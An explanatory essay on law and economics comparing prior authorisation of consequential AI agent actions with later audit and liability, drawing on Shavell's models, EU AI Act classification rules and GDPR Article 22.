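# Prior authorisation of consequential AI actions compared with later audit and liability

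## Control points before and after an AI system acts

Prior authorisation of AI actions means that someone must give permission before a company releases an AI system, before an organisation puts it to a particular use, or before the system carries out a particular act. The alternative is to let the system act and deal with the results afterwards. Auditors examine what it did, the firm behind it corrects mistakes, and courts order whoever is responsible to pay for harm. Laws on dangerous activities commonly combine the two approaches. For example, a restaurant may have to pass a safety inspection before it opens, and its owner can still face a lawsuit after a fire. How much to rely on each approach for AI is an open question, and the answer may well differ between a system that drafts emails and one that moves money.

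An AI agent is an AI system that carries out steps itself, such as sending a payment or changing a file, instead of only producing text or advice. The DRCF, a forum of four UK regulators (for competition, finance, data protection and communications), uses a similar definition in its discussion paper *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026). It counts systems that take in data, make decisions and carry out actions as agents, but not systems that only look things up. The paper ranks systems on five levels of autonomy, from a tool that does only what the user asks in the moment to an "autonomous actor" that manages resources with little human help. The "operator", in the middle, handles a bounded job from start to finish once a person has authorised it.

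A consequential action is an act or decision by an AI system that materially changes someone's money, health, liberty, rights or safety. An agent may take no consequential actions, for example if it only renames holiday photos. A scoring program that turns down a benefit claim takes one even if it never operates any other software.

Lawyers and economists call controls *ex ante* if they come before an action or harm and *ex post* if they come after it. Because harm can occur long after the act that causes it, Shavell's *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003) separates three times at which the law can intervene. The state can prevent an act, for instance by denying a company the authority to run a nuclear plant. It can punish an act whether or not anyone gets hurt, for instance by fining a hotel for operating without sprinklers. Or it can wait for harm and make the person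 who caused it pay. The hotel's fine comes after the act but before any fire, so it is *ex post* relative to the act and *ex ante* relative to the harm. For AI agents, the natural reference point is the action, since that is the last moment at which anyone can stop it.

### One payment, from approval to lawsuit

A UK bank might build an agent to pay suppliers' invoices for its small-business customers. Before launch, a committee inside the bank would read the test results, approve the system and set conditions on its use. The agent could pay existing payees up to £5,000 by itself, but it would have to refer anything larger, and any payment to a new payee, to a member of staff. The DRCF mentions human approval steps and spending limits among the safety controls that often accompany more autonomous agents.

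One Tuesday a joinery firm that is a customer of the bank receives an invoice for £40,000. The agent matches the invoice to an order and proposes to pay it into an account the firm has never paid. The bank's escalation rule, which sets out when the agent must stop and refer an action to a human, applies on two grounds. A bank employee looks at the proposal and approves it, the agent sends the money, and the bank's software logs the invoice, the proposal, the employee's name and the time. On Thursday the monitoring team notices that money from three other customers has gone to the same account, and the bank suspends the agent's power to pay new payees. An audit the following month finds that employees spent a median of nine seconds on each referral, looking at a screen that did not show the supplier's previous bank details. The account belonged to a fraudster. The bank refunds the joinery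 firm but rejects a claim from another customer, who then sues the bank.

Each of these steps around the payment is a control point, a moment when someone can permit, limit, stop, examine or sanction what an AI system does. Approval, conditions and referral come before the money leaves, and logging, monitoring, suspension, audit, refund and lawsuit come after. The suspension comes too late to protect the joinery firm but in time to protect the next customer. Shavell allows for this kind of case. In his simple model a person commits one act, but he notes that where people commit several, the state may prevent one act because of an earlier one.

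Agents also change how easy it is to place a control point before an act. A person who shops, accepts terms and pays by hand pauses at every screen. The DRCF warns that an agent can bundle these steps and run them rapidly or in parallel, so that the customer never decides on each one separately. A pause then exists only if a developer has built one, and it has to come at the right time. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, follow a delegated act through seven stages (permission, action, trace, checkpoint, validation, recovery and contestation) and observe that a checkpoint after payment "records consent too late".

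Shi and DiFranzo also examined 63 research papers, technical documents and other public sources on agents to see which of these stages an outsider could reconstruct. Access to tools was clearly visible in 40 and monitoring traces in 37. The placement of checkpoints was clearly visible in 6, recovery in 2 and a way to contest the action in 1. They chose sources rich in technical detail, and they counted what developers publish, which may be less than they build. Even so, an outsider using documents like these would find it far easier to learn what the bank's agent can do than to learn at what points someone could have stopped it.

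### What needs permission, and who gives it

In the joinery firm's case, the question "Was it authorised?" is ambiguous because permission can apply to the firm, the system, the use or the single act.

Permission for a firm lets it do a certain kind of business. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator for finance, has no requirements specific to AI agents, but the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) points out that a firm deploying one may need to consider whether it has the necessary permissions, for example to give financial advice. Permission for a system covers a particular piece of software, which leaves open how much the developer may change before asking again. Permission for a use covers what the software is for. The DRCF gives the example of a retailer's customer assistant that answers queries and arranges returns. If the assistant begins to recommend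 store credit or insurance, the firm or that use of the assistant could need FCA authorisation, even though the software is the same.

Prior authorisation can cover a single act, as it does in EU law on policing. Article 5(3) of the AI Act, the EU's main statute on artificial intelligence, requires prior authorisation each time police use real-time remote biometric identification in public places (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). In practice, this mostly means live face recognition. The police must also assess the effects on fundamental rights and register the system, though in urgent cases they may register later. Recital 35, an explanatory note to the Act, calls for an "express and specific authorisation" for each use, again with exceptions for urgency. What counts as one use still depends on how the rule is drafted. One authorised use of a camera system may involve thousands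 of face comparisons that no judge reviews individually.

Permission for a firm, a system, a use or a single act is weak evidence about the other three. A licensed bank can still use an error-prone agent, and an agent with a low error rate can still receive a fake invoice. The fraud in the bank's case could happen even with a properly licensed firm, a well-tested system and an approved use. Only a check on the act itself could have caught it, but the employee who made that check could not see the fact needed to detect the fraud.

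Permission can come from the firm itself, an outside assessor, a regulator or a court. Every approval specific to the agent came from inside the bank. EU law on AI uses all four sources. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out the AI Act's rules for biometric systems. A provider (the organisation that supplies the system) that has fully applied the recognised technical standards may check the system itself or go to a "notified body", an outside organisation designated to assess products against EU rules. Otherwise, it must go to the notified body. If the system is for the police or for immigration or asylum authorities, a public supervisor takes the notified body's place. A judge or an independent administrative authority decides whether the police may use live face recognition in a given case.

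These gatekeepers differ in what they stand to lose. The bank's committee answers to the people who want the product launched. It can also quickly change its own conditions, such as by raising the £5,000 limit to £50,000 if the queue of referrals grows too long. An outside gatekeeper's conditions are harder to change, which is a major reason for having one.

### Rules, notices and registers

Many duties that apply before an action do not involve permission. *The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) gives a strict definition of a permit in American administrative law, as an agency's discretionary grant of permission, made under a statute and open to review by a court, to do something that the statute would otherwise prohibit. The paper places permits on a spectrum between exemption, where nobody needs permission, and prohibition, where nobody can get it. Under a general permit, at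 the lenient end, the agency approves a whole category of activity in advance, and anyone in the category may go ahead unless the agency withdraws its approval. Under a specific permit, at the strict end, the activity stays illegal until the agency has looked at the particular applicant and agreed.

Three other instruments are closely related. A general rule lets a firm act without asking, provided that it meets a standard. For example, the FCA's Consumer Duty requires financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. A notification duty requires the firm to tell the authority before it acts. Registration requires the firm to enter itself or its product in a list. The practical difference is whether the firm has to wait for an answer. The table applies each instrument to the bank's invoice agent; the registration, notification and authorisation duties in it are hypothetical.

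| Instrument | What the bank does before the agent starts | Can it start without an answer? |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Makes sure that the agent meets the standard | Yes |
| Registration | Enters the agent in a database | Yes, once the entry is in |
| Notification | Tells the regulator what it plans | Yes, unless the regulator steps in |
| Authorisation | Applies to the regulator and waits | No |

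The name of a procedure is a poor guide to which of these a statute has created. The EU's Services Directive treats a procedure as an authorisation scheme whenever a business must in effect obtain a decision from an authority. That decision may be implied, and silence can count as approval. Entry in a professional register counts as authorisation if nobody may practise without it, and so does a declaration if the business must wait for an acknowledgement before it can lawfully begin. The directive does not apply to financial services, so it does not govern the bank, but its definition is useful in other settings. Notification can be a borderline case. In the "notice-of-intent" systems that Biber and Ruhl describe, a company tells the agency what it is about to do and proceeds unless the agency moves to halt it. They class this as a form of general permit, since the agency gave its permission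 to everyone in advance.

Under the AI Act, a provider can judge that its system is not high-risk, even in a sensitive field, because it poses no significant risk of harm. The provider must document its reasoning before release and register the system in an EU database, but it does not have to wait for anyone to agree. The register helps supervisors find these systems, and authorities can ask to see the reasoning. The July 2026 amendments known as the Digital Omnibus kept the registration duty but reduced the information that providers must supply (Council of the EU, 2026).

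The Services Directive also lets a member state impose an authorisation scheme only if a less restrictive measure would not be enough, in particular because a later inspection "would take place too late to be genuinely effective" (EUR-Lex). In the payment example, an audit next month could find the fault in the approval screen, but it would be too late to recover money that the fraudster had already moved on.

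### When liability takes effect

Courts impose liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, only after harm has happened, but the prospect of liability affects what people do beforehand. *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012) gives the example of a restaurant owner who can install sprinklers for $2,000. A fire would cause $100,000 of harm, and sprinklers reduce the long-term risk of one from 4 percent to 1 percent. Under a negligence rule, the owner pays for a fire only if the court finds that the required sprinklers were missing. An owner without sprinklers therefore faces an expected bill of 4 percent of $100,000, or $4,000, while an owner with sprinklers spends $2,000 and owes nothing further. The sensible owner buys the sprinklers before any fire happens.

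A regulator who requires sprinklers aims at the same conduct as the court, but checks for them whether or not a fire occurs, while the court checks only after one. Ex ante and ex post control therefore differ in when the authority intervenes, though both create incentives before any harm occurs. A bank that expects to lose five lawsuits a year over payments like the joinery firm's, at £40,000 each, would gain from any check that prevents these losses for less than £200,000 a year, and it would gain most by installing the check before the first claim. It might also decide not to let an agent pay new payees at all. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) includes both effects of liability, on how much care people take and on whether they engage in the activity at all.

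The sprinkler result depends on assumptions, including that the owner has enough assets to pay damages and that victims sue whenever they are harmed. When these assumptions fail, the threat of a lawsuit has less effect on how the owner behaves before any harm occurs.

### A provider that certifies its own system

Self-certification is a hard case for these definitions. The EU's AI Act treats most software for screening job applicants as high-risk. Once the Act's high-risk duties apply, a company that sells high-risk screening software in the EU must complete a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before it puts the product on the market. For this kind of system, the European Commission's text of Article 43 prescribes a procedure based on "internal control", with no notified body involved. The provider verifies its own quality management system, examines its technical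 documentation against the requirements, and verifies its design and development process, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. The Digital Omnibus has since amended Article 43, but the changes that the Council of the EU describes concern AI in products that other EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

The duty is ex ante, because a company that releases the product without the assessment breaks the law even if no applicant ever suffers. Yet nobody outside the company gives permission. There is no agency decision, which Biber and Ruhl require for a permit, and no express or implied decision by an authority, which an authorisation scheme under the Services Directive requires. Although a conscientious company will sometimes refuse to release its own product, a company that approves itself gives permission only in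 a weak sense. The arrangement is better described as a general rule with a compulsory self-check.

If controls are classified by when an authority first examines the system, the job-screening software may belong with the ex post controls, even though the statute puts the assessment before release, because a supervisor may open the file only after a complaint. The file is still useful because it commits the provider in writing to what it checked and found. The Act also allows a stricter approach. Under Article 43, the European Commission may move systems of this kind to assessment by a notified body, after considering how well internal control has prevented harm and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work.

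## The economic case for prevention and for liability

The restaurant owner in the sprinkler example spent $2,000 on sprinklers because they expected to pay $4,000 in damages without them. An owner with only $10,000 in assets could lose no more than that in court, so their expected payment would be $400. Sprinklers would not be worth buying for that owner, even though a fire would do just as much harm. Failures like this are a large part of the economic argument for setting requirements in advance.

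*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares liability and regulation on four counts: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether it would face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Firms often know their own risks better than officials do, which favours liability because it leaves the choice of precautions to the firm. Regulation looks better when firms could not pay or victims would not sue.

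*In Praise of Some Ex Post Regulation* (2016) finds no consensus among scholars that ex post control is generally more efficient than ex ante control, although its author has argued for the advantages of ex post control.

### The model

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, turns the first three of these considerations into a formula. A firm spends x on care, and p(x) is the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises. An accident does harm h. The best level of care for society minimises the cost of precautions plus the expected harm:

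x + p(x)h

At that level, one more dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. A firm that faces only liability minimises something smaller:

x + p(x)·q·min(h, y)

An accident costs a firm q × min(h, y) on average, where q is the chance that the victim sues, h is the harm, and y is the firm's assets. The formula uses the smaller of h and y because a firm cannot pay more than it has. A firm with $60,000 that might do $100,000 of harm, and that expects a lawsuit half the time, therefore treats an accident as a loss of $30,000, and takes only as much care as would be right if the harm were $30,000.

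The regulator in the model sets a standard that every firm must meet before it starts. Neither q nor y affects this standard, because a firm must comply whether or not anyone could collect from it later. But the regulator knows only how h varies across firms, not its value for any particular firm, so it must apply the same standard to all of them. The best uniform standard suits a firm of average risk, so it makes safer firms spend too much and lets more dangerous firms spend too little.

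### Shavell's example in numbers

Shavell assumes that a firm spending x dollars on care has an accident with probability p(x) = e^(−0.1x), so each extra $10 of care cuts the chance of an accident by 63 percent. The potential harm, h, is spread evenly across firms from $10,000 to $100,000. Ideal care minimises the sum of care spending and expected harm, x + e^(−0.1x)h. It equals 10·ln(0.1h), which is $69.08 for the least harmful firm and $92.10 for the most harmful. The best uniform standard is $86.12, the ideal amount for a firm that would do $55,000 of harm. Under liability, a firm spends 10·ln(0.1·q·min(h, y)), where q is the chance that it is sued after causing harm and y is the value of its assets.

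The table covers his three combinations of assets and chance of suit and uses his standards. The average costs per firm, which include care and expected harm, follow from his formulas.

| Assets and chance of suit | Cost, liability alone | Cost, uniform standard alone | Best standard alongside liability | Cost, both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 and 90% | $94.77 | $96.12 | $70 | $94.77 |
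| $70,000 and 65% | $96.21 | $96.12 | $76 | $96.07 |
| $60,000 and 50% | $99.46 | $96.12 | $86.12 | $96.12 |

If every firm took ideal care, the average cost would be $94.66. Shavell reports that liability is better than regulation when firms have assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of being sued, and also when they have $70,000 and a 65% chance, but that regulation is better when they have $60,000 and a 50% chance. The formulas confirm the first and third results, but in the second case the two are effectively tied, with regulation better by a few cents.

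Using both methods lets the regulator set a lower standard. With $80,000 and 90%, a standard of $70 affects only firms that would do less than about $13,000 of harm, because the threat of a lawsuit already makes the others spend more. With $70,000 and 65%, a standard of $76 affects only firms below about $31,000. The lower standard stops safe firms from overspending, while liability keeps the dangerous ones spending more than the standard requires. With $60,000 and 50%, liability is too weak to do this, so it adds nothing and the best standard is still $86.12.

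The gains from using both methods together are tiny here, less than a cent in one case and about five cents in the other. The example is good evidence of when each method helps, but not of how much a real economy would gain.

It also helps explain when individual permits are worthwhile. A regulator who examined each firm and learned its exact h could require ideal care from everyone, which would lower the average cost from $96.12 to $94.66. In this example, the examination is worth doing only if it costs less than $1.46 per firm. Case-by-case authorisation must likewise justify its cost by finding differences between applicants that a general rule would miss.

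### Better records and more insurance

In this example the chance of an accident is 10 divided by q·min(h, y), so doubling q, the chance of a lawsuit, halves the chance of an accident. Traceability, the ability to reconstruct from records what a system did, on whose authority and with what result, raises q because it helps victims find and sue the right firm. Insurance raises y because the insurer can pay when the firm cannot.

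Better records and insurance can both change which method is better. If better records raised the chance of suit from 50% to 90% for firms with $60,000 in assets, the average cost under liability would fall from $99.46 to $95.13, which is less than the cost of the uniform standard. If those firms instead bought insurance against the largest possible harm, and the chance of suit stayed at 50%, the cost would fall only to $97.73. Even for fully insured firms, the chance of suit would have to reach about 61% before liability matched the standard. If a firm were certain to be sued, liability would match the standard once the firm had assets of about $40,000, less than half of the largest possible harm.

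Logs and liability insurance both reduce the need for prior control, but each has a problem. Victims can only use logs as evidence if the firm has kept them, and a firm that fears lawsuits has a reason not to. A duty to keep logs must therefore apply before any harm occurs, even in a system that otherwise relies on courts. An insured firm pays premiums instead of damages, so its incentive to take care depends on whether the insurer charges careless firms more. Cover may also be hard to get. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) points to recent efforts by major insurers to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies.

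### Inspecting conduct or waiting for results

Shavell's model leaves out running costs, but he estimates them for his example. About 3 firms in 10,000 have an accident. If legal work averages $200 per accident, allowing for the many disputes that settle, the liability system costs about 6 cents per firm. (His footnote gives 18 cents, apparently a multiplication error.) It would be difficult to inspect every firm for less than that, although a regulator could save money by inspecting only a few firms at random.

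Donald Wittman's 1977 article *Prior Regulation versus Post Liability* describes the choice in its subtitle as one "Between Input and Output Monitoring". A police officer with a speed gun monitors an input, and a court that hears a collision case monitors an output. Inputs are worth monitoring when they are easy to see and closely related to harm, as speed is near a school. Monitoring outputs is better when many different precautions could work and officials cannot tell which suit a particular firm.

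Software changes these costs. A bank can have a program compare every proposed payment with the supplier's previous account details for almost nothing, and can find out whether the comparison took place without waiting for a fraud. For such checks, the courts' cost advantage could disappear. It remains large when a person has to do the checking, because someone must pay for that person's time on harmless payments as well as harmful ones.

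### When nobody can predict the court

Shavell's case for using both methods assumes that some firms cannot pay damages or will not be sued. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reach a similar conclusion without either assumption. In their analysis, whether the two methods are substitutes or complements depends on how well firms can predict what a court will require.

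Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen set out the reasoning in a 1987 working paper. Under a negligence rule, a firm learns only after an accident how much care the court requires. Suppose a bank already spends the ideal amount on checking its payment agent. It still expects £50,000 of harm and thinks there is a 50% chance that a court would find it negligent. Another £1,000 of checks would prevent £1,000 of harm. The bank expects to pay for only half of that harm, so preventing it saves the bank £500 in expected liability.

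The extra checks also make a finding of negligence less likely. If the courts' standard is fairly settled, spending £1,000 might reduce the chance by five percentage points, which saves the bank another £2,500. The bank then gains £3,000 in total for £1,000, so it will spend more than the ideal amount. If the standard is very uncertain, £1,000 might reduce the chance by only half a percentage point, which saves £250. The bank then gains only £750 for £1,000, so it will spend less than the ideal amount.

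A regulatory minimum leads a firm to take more care, because the firm can rule out any court standard below the minimum. This helps if the firm would otherwise take too little care, and makes matters worse if it would already take too much. Where the minimum does help, Kolstad and colleagues find that it should generally be lower than ideal care, since uncertainty about the court pushes firms above the minimum. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on their paper *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found a gap in the proof. It used average damages instead of the average damages in cases that the firm loses. The argument still holds if courts award the expected harm and if whatever makes the court's view uncertain does not also affect the chance of an accident.

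A 1987 paper used genetic engineering as its example of an uncertain standard and car accidents as its example of a settled one. AI agents are closer to genetic engineering. California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, depends partly on whether the company's safeguards were adequate, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026). A modest minimum standard is likely to help for now, but the argument for it will weaken as courts decide more such cases.

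Unpredictable courts can also be a reason to protect approved firms from lawsuits. *Litigation and Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) studies activities that benefit society more than they benefit the firm, such as developing a new drug. If courts sometimes mistakenly hold careful firms liable, some of those firms will never start such activities. A regulator who examines the product first can reassure them, even though regulators make mistakes too. Approval should rule out later negligence claims if the activity is worth having even when an unsafe firm skips its precautions. Otherwise, approved firms should still face claims, but for lower damages. The paper suggests that full protection might suit vaccines but not aeroplanes. By the same test, it might suit an AI system that finds early cancers and whose maker earns only a small part of what patients gain, but it would not suit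 an agent that is worth using only with its safety checks on.

Schwartzstein and Shleifer also object to the argument from inability to pay, noting that regulators often concentrate on large corporations, which have money and can buy insurance. One reply is that a big company can still do more harm than it could pay for; Shavell gives nuclear accidents and the mass use of a harmful drug as examples. Another is that wealth does not make a firm easier to sue. If a hiring system slightly reduces each of 100,000 applicants' chances of getting a job, its maker could afford the damages, but few applicants would know they had a claim.

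### Mandatory testing for AI

The model in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* lets a developer release a system to a few users first and learn from what happens, a choice that Shavell's firms do not have. The basic problem is that the developer ignores most of the harm to others. Suppose 1,000 households could use a system that is worth $100 to each user, and each new user imposes a small cost on every household. Release is good for society only if that cost is below about 10 cents, but a developer who bears only one household's share of the harm would release the system at any cost up to $100.

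In the first version of their paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) find that developers still make AI systems too novel when release requires a regulator's approval. The developer decides how novel to make the system before the regulator sees it. Approval stops the most harmful releases, but the developer still ignores most of the harm from systems that pass. Making the developer pay for all harm solves the problem, provided the developer can pay. If damages cannot exceed revenue, the developer has too little reason to test before a full release.

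Even with that cap, combining mandatory testing with liability reaches the best outcome whenever a test is worthwhile. In this version, a test reveals the harm exactly. A developer who learns that damages would take all the revenue withdraws the system voluntarily, so nobody needs to approve the release. However, developers must also test systems that were safe enough to release immediately.

The May 2026 version reaches a different main result. Guerreiro and colleagues now assume that developers are more optimistic about harm than the rest of society, and that even a good test leaves some doubt. Optimistic developers underestimate future damages. Under full liability, a developer who expects half as much harm as everyone else does would release the system in the example at a cost of 20 cents instead of 10. An upfront tax could correct for this only if the regulator knew how optimistic each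 developer was, but developers would pretend to be pessimistic to lower their tax.

The best policy in the new model has two stages. The regulator first either allows full release or caps the number of test users. If it sets a cap, it either approves the system after the test or orders its withdrawal. The regulator does not need to know what developers believe, because every developer in the model wants at least as many test users as the cap allows.

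The two results are compatible, since each version leaves out a problem that the other includes. The 2026 model starts with a finished system, so it drops the developer's choice of how novel to make the system. It also measures welfare by society's beliefs, which the regulator shares. If the developer's optimism is correct, the same policy will block good systems, and this will still count as a success in the model. The paper therefore makes a strong case for testing, since a test can show either the developer or the regulator to be wrong, and a weaker case for giving the regulator the final decision when the test is inconclusive.

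Developers sometimes restrict a release without a legal duty to do so. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, the limited release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in April 2026. In Guerreiro and colleagues' own model, a developer tests voluntarily when it is very uncertain about harm to itself. When the risk is moderate, the developer would release immediately, even though testing first would be better for society.

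### Harm that cannot be undone

Irreversible harm makes waiting more valuable. Suppose an AI system has a useful life of ten years and is equally likely to produce benefits of £10 million a year or net harm of £8 million a year. A small one-year trial would show which outcome to expect.

If release is irreversible, releasing now has an expected value of £10 million (half of £100 million in benefits minus half of £80 million in harm). Waiting for the trial is worth £45 million, because it offers an even chance of nine good years and no risk of bad ones. If the only change is that the operator can withdraw the system after its first year, immediate release is worth £46 million, slightly more than waiting.

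Many AI systems are only partly reversible. A company can switch off an agent that runs on its own servers, but doing so does not reverse the payments the agent has made. A company also cannot recall a model once other people have downloaded it. Prior authorisation is most useful for the steps that nobody can reverse, which may be a small part of what a system does.

Waiting helps only if someone learns something in the meantime. Guerreiro and colleagues contrast two earlier papers on how that learning happens. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that information about disasters arrives with time, which is a reason to delay. Gans (2024) assumes that the information comes from using the technology, which can justify faster adoption if adoption is reversible. The 2026 model offers little insight into irreversible release, which it represents by giving the future no weight. Waiting then has no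 value, so the regulator compares only expected benefits with expected harm.

Delay can also cause irreversible harm. If the system in the example detects strokes, patients it would have saved may die during the trial year. A regulator who counts only the deaths that a release might cause will wait too long.

### Whether the premises hold for AI

Shavell's argument for liability assumes that firms know more about their risks than regulators do. He asks how much an authority would know about the chance that a particular tree in his garden will damage a neighbour's garage. With AI, knowledge of the risks is divided among several organisations. A bank knows its customers and its payment limits, the developer of the underlying model knows how the model fails in tests, and a regulator that collects reports from fifty banks may be the first to notice a new kind of fraud.

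An extension of Shavell's model divides harm into a component that only the firm knows and another, of $0, $10,000 or $20,000, that only the regulator knows. If the firm has assets of $80,000 and faces a 90% chance of suit, the best standard to use alongside liability is $0 when the regulator's component is $0, $70 when it is $10,000, and $81 when it is $20,000. A regulator who knows that a risk is smaller than firms fear should therefore impose no standard.

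With new systems, perhaps nobody knows the risk. Guerreiro and colleagues treat this as the normal case for AI and value tests because tests produce information that neither side had. Shavell's premise that the firm knows more is probably reasonable for an established use such as matching invoices to orders. It is much weaker for a model whose developer is still discovering its abilities.

Another premise is that the threat of damages reaches whoever controls the risk. Software has no assets and cannot be deterred by a lawsuit, so liability has to work through people and companies. *Operational Agency* (2026) therefore places liability on those who design, deploy and benefit from AI. This already works in a simple case that Blycha and colleagues cite, *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

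The harder cases involve agents from several organisations. Blycha and colleagues argue that current technical standards can show that an agent exists and had access to a system, but not who is legally responsible for it. The problem is real, though they are promoting their own registry-based system as the solution. Suppose an agent from one of three firms caused a $40,000 loss, and no record shows which firm. If the victim is 90% likely to sue but equally likely to pick any of the three, each firm faces a 30% chance of paying. In Shavell's example, each firm's chance of an accident would then be 1 in 1,200, compared with 1 in 3,600 if the victim always found the right firm.

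Agents can also act far more often than people, and negligence law is poor at limiting how often a firm does something risky. In Shavell's 2005 survey, strict liability makes a firm pay for all the harm it causes, so the firm takes account of that harm each time it acts. Under a negligence rule, a careful firm counts only the cost of its precautions. In the earlier example, with potential harm of $40,000, ideal care costs $82.94 and leaves $10 of expected harm. A careful firm under negligence will therefore act whenever it gains more than $82.94, although the full cost is $92.94. A regulatory standard of care has the same weakness unless the permission also limits the number of actions.

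Finally, the formula measures harm in money, and it is not obvious that money can measure a death or a night in a cell. Courts may award too little. If damages for a wrongful arrest are £5,000 and the real harm is £50,000, a firm will take only as much care as a harm one-tenth as serious would justify. Higher damages could correct this, and they would improve deterrence even when the victim has died and cannot be compensated.

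A defender of liability can add that regulators also put a price on life. An agency that requires a £2 million safety test but not a £200 million one has decided, at least roughly, how much it will spend to prevent a death. This is a good reply to the claim that regulation avoids having to value life, but it does not answer the objection that some harms are wrong to impose even if the benefits are larger and the victim is fully compensated. A legislature that takes this view of wrongful detention is no longer minimising x + p(x)h, and it may reasonably require a judge's permission in advance even if lawsuits would prevent the same number of errors more cheaply.

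## Thresholds that decide what needs permission

Examining every AI system individually would cost too much, so regulators need a quick test, called a threshold, to pick out the ones that matter. A threshold can depend on the field in which people use a system, its effect on a person, a score on a questionnaire, or a measured quantity such as the computing power used in training. All four are proxies for risk, which nobody can measure directly.

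Depending on the law, crossing a threshold can trigger a ban, a self-check, a notice to an authority or, less often, a requirement that someone else approve the system.

### Fields of use in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act sorts systems mainly by what they are for. Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, describes four classes. The Act bans some practices, such as social scoring. It allows high-risk uses only if the system meets requirements before release. For limited-risk systems such as chatbots, it requires that people be told they are dealing with a machine. It leaves everything else, including spam filters and video games, largely unregulated.

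The July 2026 amendments added two bans to the original eight. One covers AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and the other covers those that make child sexual abuse material. Both took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. It can be part of a product that other EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device, if the product needs an outside assessment. Or it can have a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including hiring, education, essential services and policing. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the high-risk duties have been delayed until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation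 (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay partly to late technical standards, and classifying systems as high-risk achieves little until there is a standard to check them against.

The list of purposes is exhaustive, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding. A system with no listed purpose stays out of this part of the high-risk class, however much harm it could do. If the bank with the invoice agent were in the EU, its agent would not be high-risk, because paying suppliers is not on the list. A system that decides whether to lend to the joinery firm would not be high-risk either, if the firm is a company, because the list covers the credit scores of people. The draft excludes even a check on the owner's own credit when the loan is for the company. A dangerous new use is not covered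 until the Commission adds it to the list, which it has the power to do.

The main way to game this threshold is through wording, because a system's class depends on the purpose its provider gives it. The European Commission tries to prevent this by looking at all of the provider's materials together. Terms of service that rule out hiring do not keep a product out of the high-risk class if its advertisements show recruiters using it. A general-purpose system sold as suitable for almost anything counts as high-risk wherever high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable. The draft also treats several modules, or the linked actions of an agent, as one system if together they serve a listed purpose, so a provider cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a product into harmless-looking parts.

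The new definition of a "safety component" in a product also depends on the provider's stated purpose. It excludes AI intended only for purposes such as convenience or better performance. Software that adjusts a lift's speed to save energy would therefore not be a safety component unless its failure could endanger passengers.

### The exemption for preparatory work

A provider can keep a system with a listed purpose out of the high-risk class if the system does one of four limited jobs: a narrow procedural task, improving work that a human has finished, detecting patterns in past human decisions, or preparing for an assessment. The reasoning is that such a system does not materially influence the decision.

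The European Commission distinguishes software that gives general help from software that assesses the particular case. Showing a benefits officer the relevant law may be preparatory, but recommending that the claim be refused is not. Sorting visa documents into folders marked "identity" and "travel" can also be preparatory, but not sorting them into "useful" and "less useful", because those labels influence what the officer reads.

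A system that profiles people cannot qualify for the exemption. A system profiles someone if it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their reliability or work performance. Most software that judges individuals does this, so the exemption mainly helps tools that handle documents.

Adding a human reviewer does not by itself move a system out of the high-risk class. The provider decides whether the exemption applies, but an authority that later disagrees can order the provider to comply, and can fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

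### Effects on a person

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies in every field. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects. The EU's Court of Justice reads this as a prohibition in principle. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

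The test in Article 22 of the GDPR can catch harmful uses that nobody thought to list, but a company can call the effect minor, or have an employee click "approve" and argue that the decision was not solely automated. Adding a human reviewer may therefore take a system outside Article 22 without changing its class under the AI Act.

In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a person whom a lender then refused a loan, and it argued that the lender had made the decision. On that reading, Article 22 would not apply to the agency, and the lender might be unable to explain a score it had not calculated.

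The judgment makes it harder to avoid the rule by dividing the work between two companies. It also makes the threshold depend on what customers do with the score. If one lender rejects everyone below 600 and another treats the score as one factor among ten, the same score may count as a decision for the first lender's applicants but not for the second's. The agency may not know how each lender uses the score.

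The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 kept a similar threshold but changed the rules for decisions that meet it. For most personal data, an organisation no longer needs one of the three exceptions to make a significant automated decision. It must instead tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Significant automated decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records, are still generally prohibited. Most of the control therefore now comes after the decision, and it works only if people use their rights.

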